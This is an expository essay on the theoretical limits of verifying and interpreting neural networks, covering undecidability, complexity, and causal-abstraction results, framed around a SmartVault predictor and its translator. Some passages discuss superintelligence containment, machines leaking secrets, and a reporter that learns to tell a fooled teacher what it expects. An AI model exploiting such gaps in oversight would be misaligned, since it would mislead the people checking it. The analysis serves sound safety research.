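The corner marks stand for the code of φ. For example, if ℙ gives a sentence probability 0.62, it must give probability 1 to the claim that this sentence's probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63.

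The principle uses strict inequalities because covering exact values would lead to a contradiction. Take a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "the probability of *G* is less than 0.3". If ℙ(*G*) were below 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to the claim that it was below 0.3, which is *G*, so ℙ(*G*) would be 1. If ℙ(*G*) were above 0.3, the same reasoning would make it 0. So ℙ(*G*) must be exactly 0.3. If the principle also covered exact values, ℙ would give probability 1 to "the probability of *G* is 0.3". That claim implies that *G* is false, so ℙ(*G*) would have to be 0 as well as 0.3. With strict inequalities, ℙ can give probability 1 to the value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, while giving probability 0.3 to its being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more.

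To prove that such an assignment exists, we take any assignment *Q* and collect all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every correct statement of the form "*Q*'s probability for φ is strictly between *a* and *b*". The collection is never empty, because we can interpret the symbol *P* as *Q* and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. Any average of two assignments in the collection is also in it. If a sequence of assignments *Q* approaches a limit, and a matching sequence from their collections does too, the second limit is in the first limit's collection. This step needs the strict inequalities, because numbers that approach a point strictly inside an interval must eventually enter it, but numbers that approach an endpoint may stay outside. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which generalizes the argument about the crossing graph, then guarantees that some assignment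 belongs to its own collection and therefore satisfies the reflection principle.

The proof doesn't provide a way to compute the assignment, nor does it provide exact self-knowledge. If ℙ gives probability 1 to the general claim that it obeys the reflection principle, a contradiction follows. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) reports a related difficulty. If we add to a minimal set of axioms the rule that whatever has probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1, a probabilistic liar sentence makes the system inconsistent. The rule could still hold in particular cases.

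MIRI argued for using probabilities instead of truth gaps because Kripke's approach leaves too much undefined. It doesn't limit how many sentences lack a truth value, and many useful sentences about the system itself lack one. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* combines the two approaches by applying Kripke's construction to probabilities. For some sentences, it may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

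*Logical Induction* (2016) supplies the missing algorithm, though with weaker guarantees. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. For each day there is a sentence equivalent to "the algorithm gives this sentence a probability below 80% today". Its probabilities for these sentences converge on 80%, and the share of them that are true keeps returning to around 80%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates the idea with a brain scanner that reads a person's confidence in the claim that this same confidence is below a threshold. The claim is false if the confidence is above the threshold and true if it is below, so the person's confidence moves towards the threshold until it is hard to tell which side the scanner will report.

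This doesn't solve the translator's problem with the thief with the 50% rule. The thief acts on the number on the screen, which either exceeds 50% or doesn't, so a tiny uncertainty inside the system about whether the number exceeds 50% makes no difference.

### How much this costs in practice

Any given translator will face infinitely many questions it can't answer correctly, because we can always add "and is seven a prime number?" to one such question to make another. But we lose very little information about the world as a result. We can instead ask, "If you predict that the diamond will stay, will the thief take it?" and "If you predict that it will go, will he take it?" The answers, yes and no, describe the thief's plan completely, and they don't depend on what the translator says, provided the thief reacts only to the original prediction.

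The SmartVault's operators are more likely than a thief to cause this problem. Suppose they have a plan that would lose the diamond, and they ask, "Will the diamond be safe tonight?" If the translator answers yes, they carry out the plan and lose the diamond. If it answers no, they cancel the plan and the diamond is safe. Either answer turns out to be false, even though everyone acts sensibly and the question doesn't mention the translator. They should instead ask, "If we carry out this plan, will the diamond be safe?" The correct answer is no, even if they then cancel the plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's predictor already works this way, because it takes a proposed sequence of actions as input.

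A general assurance is harder to obtain by rewording. If the operators ask, "Are all your answers true?", a yes is weak evidence that they are, because an unreliable translator could also say yes.

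## Rice's theorem and the properties of finite networks

The operators could have a second program inspect the translator's code instead of asking the translator whether its answers are true. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule this out. It concerns yes-or-no questions about programs, such as "Does this program ever open the vault?" Such a question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

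Rice's theorem, as stated in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024), is that every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

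The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program *M* halts on a given input *i*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, because a program can do the opposite of whatever an algorithm predicts about it. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses the same idea.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program opens the vault on at least one input. For any *M* and *i*, we can write a program *N* that ignores its own input, runs *M* on *i*, and then opens the vault. *N* opens the vault if *M* halts on *i*, but never reaches that step if *M* runs forever. We could therefore find out whether *M* halts on *i* by running the checker on *N*, so no such checker can exist.

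The same argument works for any nontrivial extensional property *P*. We can assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks *P*. If it has *P*, we can study the property of lacking *P* instead, because a checker for one also checks the other. Some program *Q* has *P*. Let *N* run *M* on *i* and then run *Q* on *N*'s own input. If *M* halts, *N* computes the same function as *Q* and has *P*. If *M* runs forever, so does *N*, and it lacks *P*.

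Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. For any one program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct algorithm, although we may not know which. Developers may therefore be able to check one translator attached to one network.

### What a program computes and how it computes it

One program doubles a number by adding it to itself, and another multiplies it by two. They compute the same function but only one multiplies, so whether a program multiplies isn't an extensional property, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of how many internal states a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer with an unlimited memory tape) has, which we can find by counting.

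Questions about representations are similar. Two predictors might produce the same footage for every plan even though one tracks the diamond and the other looks up the footage in an enormous table. If only one of them represents the diamond, representing the diamond isn't an extensional property. People want a translator because they can't learn everything about a predictor's internals from its outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't automatically cover what a translator does.

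Questions about how a program works can still be undecidable. One example is whether a program ever executes its last line, because our program *N* executes its last line only if *M* halts. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) lists "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions Rice's theorem covers, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because systems with identical outputs can pass through different states. The question is still undecidable for systems with unlimited memory, but we have to prove that directly from the halting problem.

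Rice's theorem becomes relevant when someone wants to check a translator on every input. Suppose researchers agree on a computable standard for what each internal state represents. They write a test program that runs the network on an input, runs the translator on the resulting state, and outputs "mismatch" if the translator's answer differs from the standard. Whether the test program ever outputs "mismatch" depends only on the function it computes. If the networks and translators can be any programs, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every such test program whether it ever outputs "mismatch".

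Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021) that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is contained. Fox disputed this using the distinction between what a machine computes and how it computes it. In his definition, a contained machine must not leak secrets in its output or while it is computing. Two machines could give the same harmless answers even if only one of them wrote a secret into its memory and erased it before answering, so containment in this sense isn't extensional.

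Fox also conjectures that any reasonable definition of intelligence includes a time limit. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. He proves that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a nontrivial trait with such a limit, because we can always slow a program down without changing its outputs. He concludes that nobody has shown these traits to be undecidable, and that nobody can settle whether they are until someone defines them precisely.

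Fox is right about the theorem, but this does little to make a general checker possible, because whether a program is fast is undecidable. A program can, on an input of length *n*, run *M* on *i* for *n* steps, then stop if *M* hasn't halted and run forever if it has. This program is fast on every input only if *M* never halts. Fox also proves that adding a finite number of programs to a nontrivial extensional trait leaves it undecidable.

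### Networks with unlimited memory

Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry numbers forward from one step to the next. Their idealised network has infinitely many memory registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size. It can add vectors, multiply them by matrices, and replace negative numbers with zero, and it may run forever. Every nontrivial extensional property of these networks is undecidable. One example is robustness, which means roughly that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

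Dantsin and Wolpert prove this by showing that their machines can run any program. But the machines include four instructions from an older model of computation: halt, set a register to zero, increase it by one, and decrease it by one, with jumps when an increase or decrease isn't possible. Those instructions are enough to run any program without the matrix operations, so the theorem applies to networks with unlimited memory and ordinary program instructions. They acknowledge that algorithms may still work for restricted classes of networks.

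A network can also have unlimited memory without extra instructions if its values can have any number of digits. To store a 5 in a unit that already holds 0.317, we add 5 and divide by 10, which gives 0.5317. We can keep adding digits this way without limit. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks whose values are exact fractions can run any program.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) built on this result to ask what neuroscientists should count as understanding a brain circuit. They model a circuit as a finite set of connected nodes that each hold a value and update it at every time step. They count a circuit as reverse engineered if someone can produce a short program that takes a desired behaviour and outputs the smallest set of interventions needed to produce it. An intervention changes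 what one node computes at one time step.

They prove that no algorithm can produce such a program for every circuit if each node can hold infinitely many values and computes a computable function. This is true even with no limit on the program's length. If the circuit already has the requested behaviour, the smallest set of interventions is empty. A correct program would therefore reveal whether the unaltered circuit has that behaviour, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Although their definition is about how the circuit works, the proof needs only the case with no interventions.

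The result depends on each node having an infinite range of values. Gurushankar and Grover show that if each node can hold only finitely many values, the circuit is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, even though its inputs can be any length. We can find out whether such a machine ever opens the vault by starting from its initial state and marking every state it can reach, because eventually there are no new states to mark. A real network that uses 16-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible values for each number, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it.

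They also give simple circuits that people can reverse engineer. In one, an *N*-by-*N* grid of nodes carries a message along its diagonal. To make the message come out at the node in row *i* and column *j* instead, we intervene on the |*i* − *j*| nodes that connect that node to the diagonal. The program that finds these nodes needs only enough memory to store two coordinates, however large the grid is.

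### All finite machines at once

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that finite hardware doesn't remove the problem. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about sentences of first-order logic. These sentences describe objects and relations using words like "not", "and", "every" and "some".

Some of these sentences are true of every finite collection of objects but false of some infinite ones. For example, suppose every object points to exactly one object, and no two point to the same one. In a finite collection, every object then has an object pointing to it. This fails for the whole numbers from 0 up if each number *n* points to *n* + 1, because nothing points to 0. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide which sentences are true of every finite collection.

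The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. If a program halts, we can write its whole run as a finite table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell it uses. For any program *M*, we can write a sentence describing a table that starts in *M*'s initial state, follows *M*'s rules from each row to the next, and ends with *M* halting. Some finite collection satisfies this sentence exactly when *M* halts, so the sentence's negation is true of every finite collection exactly when *M* never halts.

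Gumbau Mezquita concludes that checking a safety property is decidable for one fixed finite system but undecidable for all possible finite hardware configurations, and claims that an advanced AI would need a guarantee covering all of them because it could modify itself into a different configuration. The decidable problem is the relevant one for a translator attached to one existing network. Even a system that modifies itself has only finitely many possible configurations if its memory has a fixed size.

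Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for a broad class of self-modification procedures that can break a safety property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Again, this result is about arbitrary programs, and someone who retrains a particular network can check the new one afterwards. But the paper points out that the new version will act unchecked unless it waits for the check to finish.

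### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from Rice's theorem. Since no method can check every possible system, they propose building systems from parts that provably halt. A standard feed-forward network already meets this condition. It passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and each layer performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and applies a simple function to the results, so one pass always ends.

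A network whose input has *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs. Suppose a program that always halts can check whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. We can then run the network on every input and check each output with this program to determine whether the network's outputs are always acceptable. Any property that we can test in this way is decidable for such networks.

Guaranteed halting isn't enough by itself to make a program's properties decidable, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Suppose a program, on an input of length *n*, runs *M* on *i* for *n* steps and opens the vault if *M* has halted by then. This program stops on every input, but it opens the vault on some input if and only if *M* halts on *i*. Their argument works for feed-forward networks because those networks also have inputs of a fixed size.

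The same argument applies to a translator. After one pass, the network's internal state is a fixed number of bits, and the translator can be another feed-forward network that takes those bits as input. If we had a computable standard for what each state represents, we could in principle check the translator's output for every possible input.

Instead of checking every input, Melo and colleagues also suggest running the judge each time the system is used and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. For a translator, the judge would have to recognise faithful answers. But a program that could do this would already be a translator, because we could give it "yes" and "no" as answers to a question and see which it accepted.

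### What an exact answer costs

The number of possible inputs doubles with each extra bit. An input of 20 bits has about a million possible values, which a computer can test quickly. An input of 80 bits has about 10²⁴, and a computer testing a billion a second would take 38 million years to test them all. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ such pictures.

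We don't always have to test inputs one at a time. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-y).$$

Each unit is either on and outputs its total, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and we can check simple claims about it with ordinary algebra. Three units give at most eight cases, which together cover all of the infinitely many pairs of real numbers. So having infinitely many inputs doesn't by itself make a question undecidable. But a network with 1,000 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

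A cleverer method might avoid going through all the cases, but probably not for every network. We can see this by turning a well-known hard problem into a question about a network. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, and we want to satisfy three conditions: *a* or *b* is 1, *a* is 0 or *c* is 1, and *b* or *c* is 0. We use one ReLU unit to detect when each condition fails:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-c),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(b+c-1).$$

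Each unit outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds. A final unit computes ReLU(1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂ − *u*₃), which is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1 gives an output of 1, so the conditions are compatible.

We can build such a network for any list of conditions of this kind, and it can output 1 exactly when some choice of zeros and ones satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Proposed solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. A method that could verify every ReLU network that quickly would also solve every case of satisfiability that quickly.

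Researchers who look for circuits, the small parts of a network that account for some behaviour, face the same difficulty. A circuit that always outputs 0 reproduces our network of conditions only if no input meets all the conditions, so even checking that a proposed circuit matches the network on every input can be hard. Finding the smallest circuit also means choosing among many possible parts, since 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

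Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of this task in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They found that many are intractable, even when several kinds of approximate answer are allowed. Some more modest questions about circuits are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

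Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking one fixed finite system can be even harder than satisfiability if the safety specification is complex enough. In the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the problem's size. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some specifications need exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE. This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only running times that grow as a power of the problem's size, and some growth rates are faster than that but slower than exponential.

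These results all concern the worst case. A particular trained network may have regularities that make it much easier to check than a network designed to encode a hard puzzle. The theorems here neither guarantee nor rule out such regularities.

### When a network can write notes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, then reads what it has written before writing the next token. Each pass ends, but the model may never produce the marker that ends the text, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, can make endless loops possible again.

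Running a model in a loop doesn't by itself make questions about it undecidable. Suppose the model sees only the last 1,000 tokens, chooses from 50,000 possible tokens, and always makes the same choice after the same text. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of that length. If the model generates more tokens than that without stopping, it must have seen the same text twice, and it will repeat itself forever. An algorithm could therefore decide whether the model stops, though no real computer could carry out the calculation in the worst case.

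Questions about a model's behavior can become undecidable again if the model can write notes in a memory that grows without limit. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules, such as "if you are in state 3 and read a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". A network can compute any such table in one pass, and the notes can serve as the tape. If the network follows the rules without error, a general method for answering "Will this agent ever open the vault, given these notes?" would solve the halting problem.

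Any real agent has finite memory, so the question remains decidable for it. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and Melo and colleagues think designers should aim for systems that take about 2⁸⁰ steps to check. Even that would take a million computers 38 years at a billion steps a second each.

Rice's theorem leaves much of a translator's work unaffected. At any moment the network's activity and its notes are finite, and a translator can read both. It needs access to the notes because an agent may store part of its world-model there. Whether the model now expects the agent to open the vault is a question about the present state, while whether the agent will ever open it depends on everything the agent goes on to do. If the model hasn't worked out the answer to the second question, it doesn't represent one, and a faithful translator should report that.

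### Answering "cannot tell"

Software engineers regularly check programs despite Rice's theorem by using methods that are sound but incomplete, like the cautious translator that reported only what it could prove. These methods usually overestimate what a program can do. If everything in the overestimate is harmless, so is the program. If the overestimate includes something harmful, the result is inconclusive, because the program may not actually be able to do it.

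Bollig's three-unit network provides a small example. Suppose *x* and *y* are the scores from two alarms, each between 0 and 1, and we want to show that the output never exceeds 1.5. The output is the larger score, so it can't exceed 1, but the checking method doesn't know this. It works out a range for each unit separately:

| Part of the network | Range when *x* and *y* are between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
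| ReLU(*x* − *y*) | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(*y*) | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−*y*) | 0 |
| Output | 0 to 2 |

The method can't rule out an output of 2, so it returns "cannot tell". It overestimates the output because it treats the two units as independent, when in fact the first reaches 1 only if *y* is 0 and the second only if *y* is 1.

We can improve the estimate by splitting the inputs into two groups. If *y* is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. If *y* is between 0.5 and 1, the first is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. The total is at most 1.5 either way, so the method now proves the claim. With *k* equal groups, the upper limit is 1 + 1/*k*. We can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1.01 by using a hundred groups, but we can't prove that it never exceeds 1 with any number of groups. That requires a method that tracks how the units depend on each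 other, such as checking each combination of units being on or off.

By Rice's theorem, any sound method that always finishes must answer "cannot tell" for some programs when it checks arbitrary programs for a nontrivial extensional property. A better method can settle more cases, but never all of them. For a fixed feed-forward network, an exact answer can always be computed in principle, so the method answers "cannot tell" only because we have limited its running time.

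A translator could work the same way. It would return "yes" or "no" only when an analysis proved that answer correct by the agreed standard for what the network represents, and "cannot tell" otherwise. None of the theorems rules this out. But a translator that always returned "cannot tell" would also meet this requirement, so a translator's value depends on how often it returns "yes" or "no", and for which questions.

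Suppose the SmartVault's planner proposes 1,000 plans. The translator proves that the predictor represents the diamond as safe under 300 of them and as stolen under 500, but can't prove either for the other 200. If the operators choose only from the 300, they might miss a better plan among the 200, but they will never carry out a plan under which the predictor represents the diamond as stolen. If they also allowed the 200, they would lose this protection, and a planner that searches for highly rated plans might well find the ones that the analysis can't handle.

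The guarantee is only as good as the standard the researchers programmed in. If two standards both fit everything the researchers know about the network, the analysis can certify one translator by the first standard and a conflicting translator by the second.

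## Why many translations fit the same network

Two standards can conflict in this way because the evidence often fits several translations equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this point about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist visits a community whose language no outsider knows and hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because wherever there is one there is the other. Pointing doesn't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", but only after translating "same", and an unusual translation of "same" can compensate for an unusual translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict,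 and that no further fact would make one of them right.

Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can read every number inside a network and change any of them to see what happens. The question is whether this extra evidence is enough to single out one translation.

### Changing every word at once

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam gave a more mechanical version of the argument, in which the words change what they refer to but every sentence keeps its truth value. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates this version with three words and five objects, but three objects are enough to show it.

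Suppose a vault contains a diamond on a pedestal, a camera on the wall that points at the diamond, and a brick on the floor. We then shift every word by one object, so that words that applied to the diamond now apply to the camera, those that applied to the camera apply to the brick, and those that applied to the brick apply to the diamond.

| Word or phrase | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
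| "diamond" | the diamond | the camera |
| "camera" | the camera | the brick |
| "brick" | the brick | the diamond |
| "is on the pedestal" | applies to the diamond | applies to the camera |
| "points at" | holds from the camera to the diamond | holds from the brick to the camera |

"The diamond is on the pedestal" is still true, because "diamond" now refers to the camera and "is on the pedestal" now applies to it. "The camera points at the diamond" is still true, and "The brick is on the pedestal" is still false.

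Every other sentence we can build from these words also keeps its truth value. Simple sentences do because the shift moves the objects and the descriptions together. Sentences built with "not" and "and" do because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" do because the shift uses each object exactly once. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that changes nothing, and a hundred objects in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways.

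Hypothetical questions don't reveal the shift either. If a thief takes the diamond, "is on the pedestal" applies to nothing on either reading. But the argument works only if every word's meaning can shift. If we shift only "diamond" and keep the usual meaning of "is on the pedestal", the first sentence becomes false, because the camera is on the wall.

Putnam's earlier paper *Models and Reality* (1980) relied instead on a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem. Set theory proves that the real numbers can't be put in a list. The theorem implies that if set theory is consistent, it has an interpretation whose objects *can* all be listed, including those that serve as its real numbers. A theory's sentences may therefore not even determine how many objects it is about. The philosopher Jody Azzouni says of both arguments that fixing the truth values of a set of sentences can do little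 by itself to fix what the words refer to.

Putnam didn't believe that our words are this unsettled. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, which gives the example of "cat" applying to cherries, explains that he meant the absurd conclusion to count against a view he called metaphysical realism. But even if something fixes what people mean by "diamond", a researcher studying an unfamiliar network still has to find out which of its internal patterns should be translated as "diamond".

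### Why a dictionary can fit every answer and still be wrong

Suppose a reporter works from a dictionary that pairs each human phrase with a pattern of activity in the SmartVault's predictor. When someone asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the reporter looks up the pattern, checks whether it is active, and answers yes or no. It never misreads a pattern. We train it by adjusting the dictionary until its answers match a human teacher's.

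Suppose one pattern is active when the predictor represents a real diamond on the pedestal, and another is active when it predicts that the camera will show one. The teacher labels 1,000 examples. In 990 of them, the two patterns agree. In the other ten, a thief has left a convincing fake, and the teacher wrongly says that the diamond is there. A dictionary that pairs "the diamond is on the pedestal" with the first pattern makes 990 of the teacher's answers true, while one that pairs it with the second makes all 1,000 true. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, and the reporter gives the same answers as a human simulator even though it reads the network accurately.

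A more extreme reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then build a dictionary that makes it true. Something like this is possible because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. The network then only supplies patterns to attach words to. We can nearly always make answers true in this sense by choosing the interpretation afterwards. A useful reporter has to give answers that are true under the *right* interpretation, and the teacher's answers don't determine which one that is.

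More answers help to some extent. If a dictionary pairs "diamond" with a pattern that happened to be active in the same examples, a new example will often contain one without the other. But no number of examples will rule out the second dictionary above if the teacher is fooled every time. Only the teacher corrects the reporter, whereas people who translate between two human languages can get corrections from speakers of both.

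One way to make it harder for a translation to count as true is to require that its patterns have the right effects. If a pattern stands for the diamond, changing it should change the rest of the computation in the way that moving the diamond would. Researchers can test this by editing the network's activity.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. We start with a human-readable algorithm with a few variables, each computed from earlier ones. We then look for an alignment map, a function that matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

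*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a task called hierarchical equality. The input has four items, split into a left pair and a right pair, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether the two answers agree.

For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the algorithm outputs "no". In a second input, A, B, C, D, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy the second input's value for "the left pair matches" into the first run, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm outputs "yes".

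To do the same in the network, we run it on both inputs and stop at some layer. The alignment map rewrites that layer's activity in each run as an equally long list of new numbers, and assigns some of them to the variable "the left pair matches". We copy those numbers from the second run into the first, reverse the map to turn the result back into ordinary activity, and let the network finish. If it outputs "yes", it has matched the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers usually choose the algorithm by hand and train the map to maximize this accuracy.

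### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, this test rules out almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map makes them agree on every swap of values that inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
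- Different inputs never lead to the same internal state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network has a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so on ordinary inputs it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

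"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm with the same outputs as the network, as long as the network is large enough to hold it.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network receives two bits, *p* and *q*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four possible inputs, so one of its layers has four states that occur in normal use. We choose a map that rewrites them as pairs of numbers:

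$$00\to(1,1),\quad 01\to(2,2),\quad 10\to(3,3),\quad 11\to(4,4).$$

Each number in a pair identifies the whole input, so we can work out any variable's value from the first number alone. We can therefore say that the first number holds any variable we like.

Suppose we run the network on 11 but replace its first number with the one from the run on 01. This gives (2, 4), a pair that never occurs in normal use, so we can choose which internal state it stands for. We work out what the algorithm would output, then pick an unused state from which the network gives that output.

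Algorithm 1 stores *p* and later combines it with *q*. The swap takes *p* = 0 from 01 and keeps *q* = 1 from 11, so the output should be 1. Algorithm 2 stores "*p* or *q*" and later outputs 1 if this is true and "*p* and *q*" is false. The swap takes "*p* or *q*" from 01 and keeps "*p* and *q*" from 11. Both are true, so the output should be 0. We make a map for Algorithm 1 that sends (2, 4) to a state with output 1, and a map for Algorithm 2 that sends it to a state with output 0. Once we do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, both algorithms match the network perfectly, though they imply different intermediate steps in its computation.

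The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and there are always enough unused states to do so. A slight change to a state changes the network's output probabilities only slightly, so if one state leads to a given output without a tie, then every state in some region around it does too. That region contains more states than any list can hold, even an infinite one, while the states needed for runs and swaps can all be listed.

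For the SmartVault, the theorem means that a perfect score doesn't show whether the predictor keeps track of the diamond. One algorithm could work out where the diamond is and whether someone has tampered with the camera, and then compute the footage. Another could compute the footage directly. If they predict the same footage as the network, both can get a perfect score. As long as different inputs lead to different states, a sufficiently complicated map can recover from the state anything that can be computed from the input, whether or not the network uses it.

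Real networks meet the assumptions only approximately. Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, but the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. They acknowledge that some language models may be unable to produce certain outputs, although earlier work suggests that this is rare. The argument about regions also doesn't strictly apply to networks with finitely many states, but these networks usually have far more states than there are pairs of inputs to swap between. For example, ten-word texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words give about 10⁹⁴ pairs, while a layer of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

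The theorem's map is also a kind of lookup table, with an entry for every possible swap. The table would be too large to write out, and the theorem doesn't imply that training would find such a map.

### Maps that researchers can train

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest picks out individual units. A linear map makes each new number a weighted sum of the old ones, which amounts to rotating the space of activity. A non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

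For the hierarchical equality task, they used a small network with three layers of 16 units, which was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm above fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might have taken as evidence that the network handles the two comparisons early and has discarded them by the end. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed that evidence.

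They then replaced the trained network with one whose weights were still random. The most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy, although the network had learned nothing about the task.

The results on language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested models from Pythia, an openly available family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights, at every size tested.

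The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these random models. A map can still succeed on them because every swap passes through it on the way back into the network. The map can learn to recognise the two names and their order in the sentence, then output a state that happens to make the network produce the right name. In that case, the map is solving the task and using the network only to produce the outputs.

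Simpler maps worked better as the language model was trained. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, improving roughly as the model's own performance did. This suggests that training organises the relevant information so that a simpler map can extract it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they can't justify it formally.

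They also ran a more demanding test, with different names in the sentences used to train the map and those used to test it. The main experiment had used the same names in both. With different names, they could no longer find a working map for the random model, but for the trained model a non-linear map still matched perfectly and a linear one did fairly well. A map that has only memorised names should fail this test. They ran it on one model and one task, so it isn't yet a general method, but it distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the original accuracy score did not.

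### Many explanations of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity with very simple maps, so overpowered maps don't explain all of it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations made of logic gates such as "and" and "or". Their maps only assign ranges of activity in the chosen units to 0 or 1.

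They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly when everything else in the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways of labelling its units with logic gates that agreed with the units' activity. The average was about 536. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them on every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

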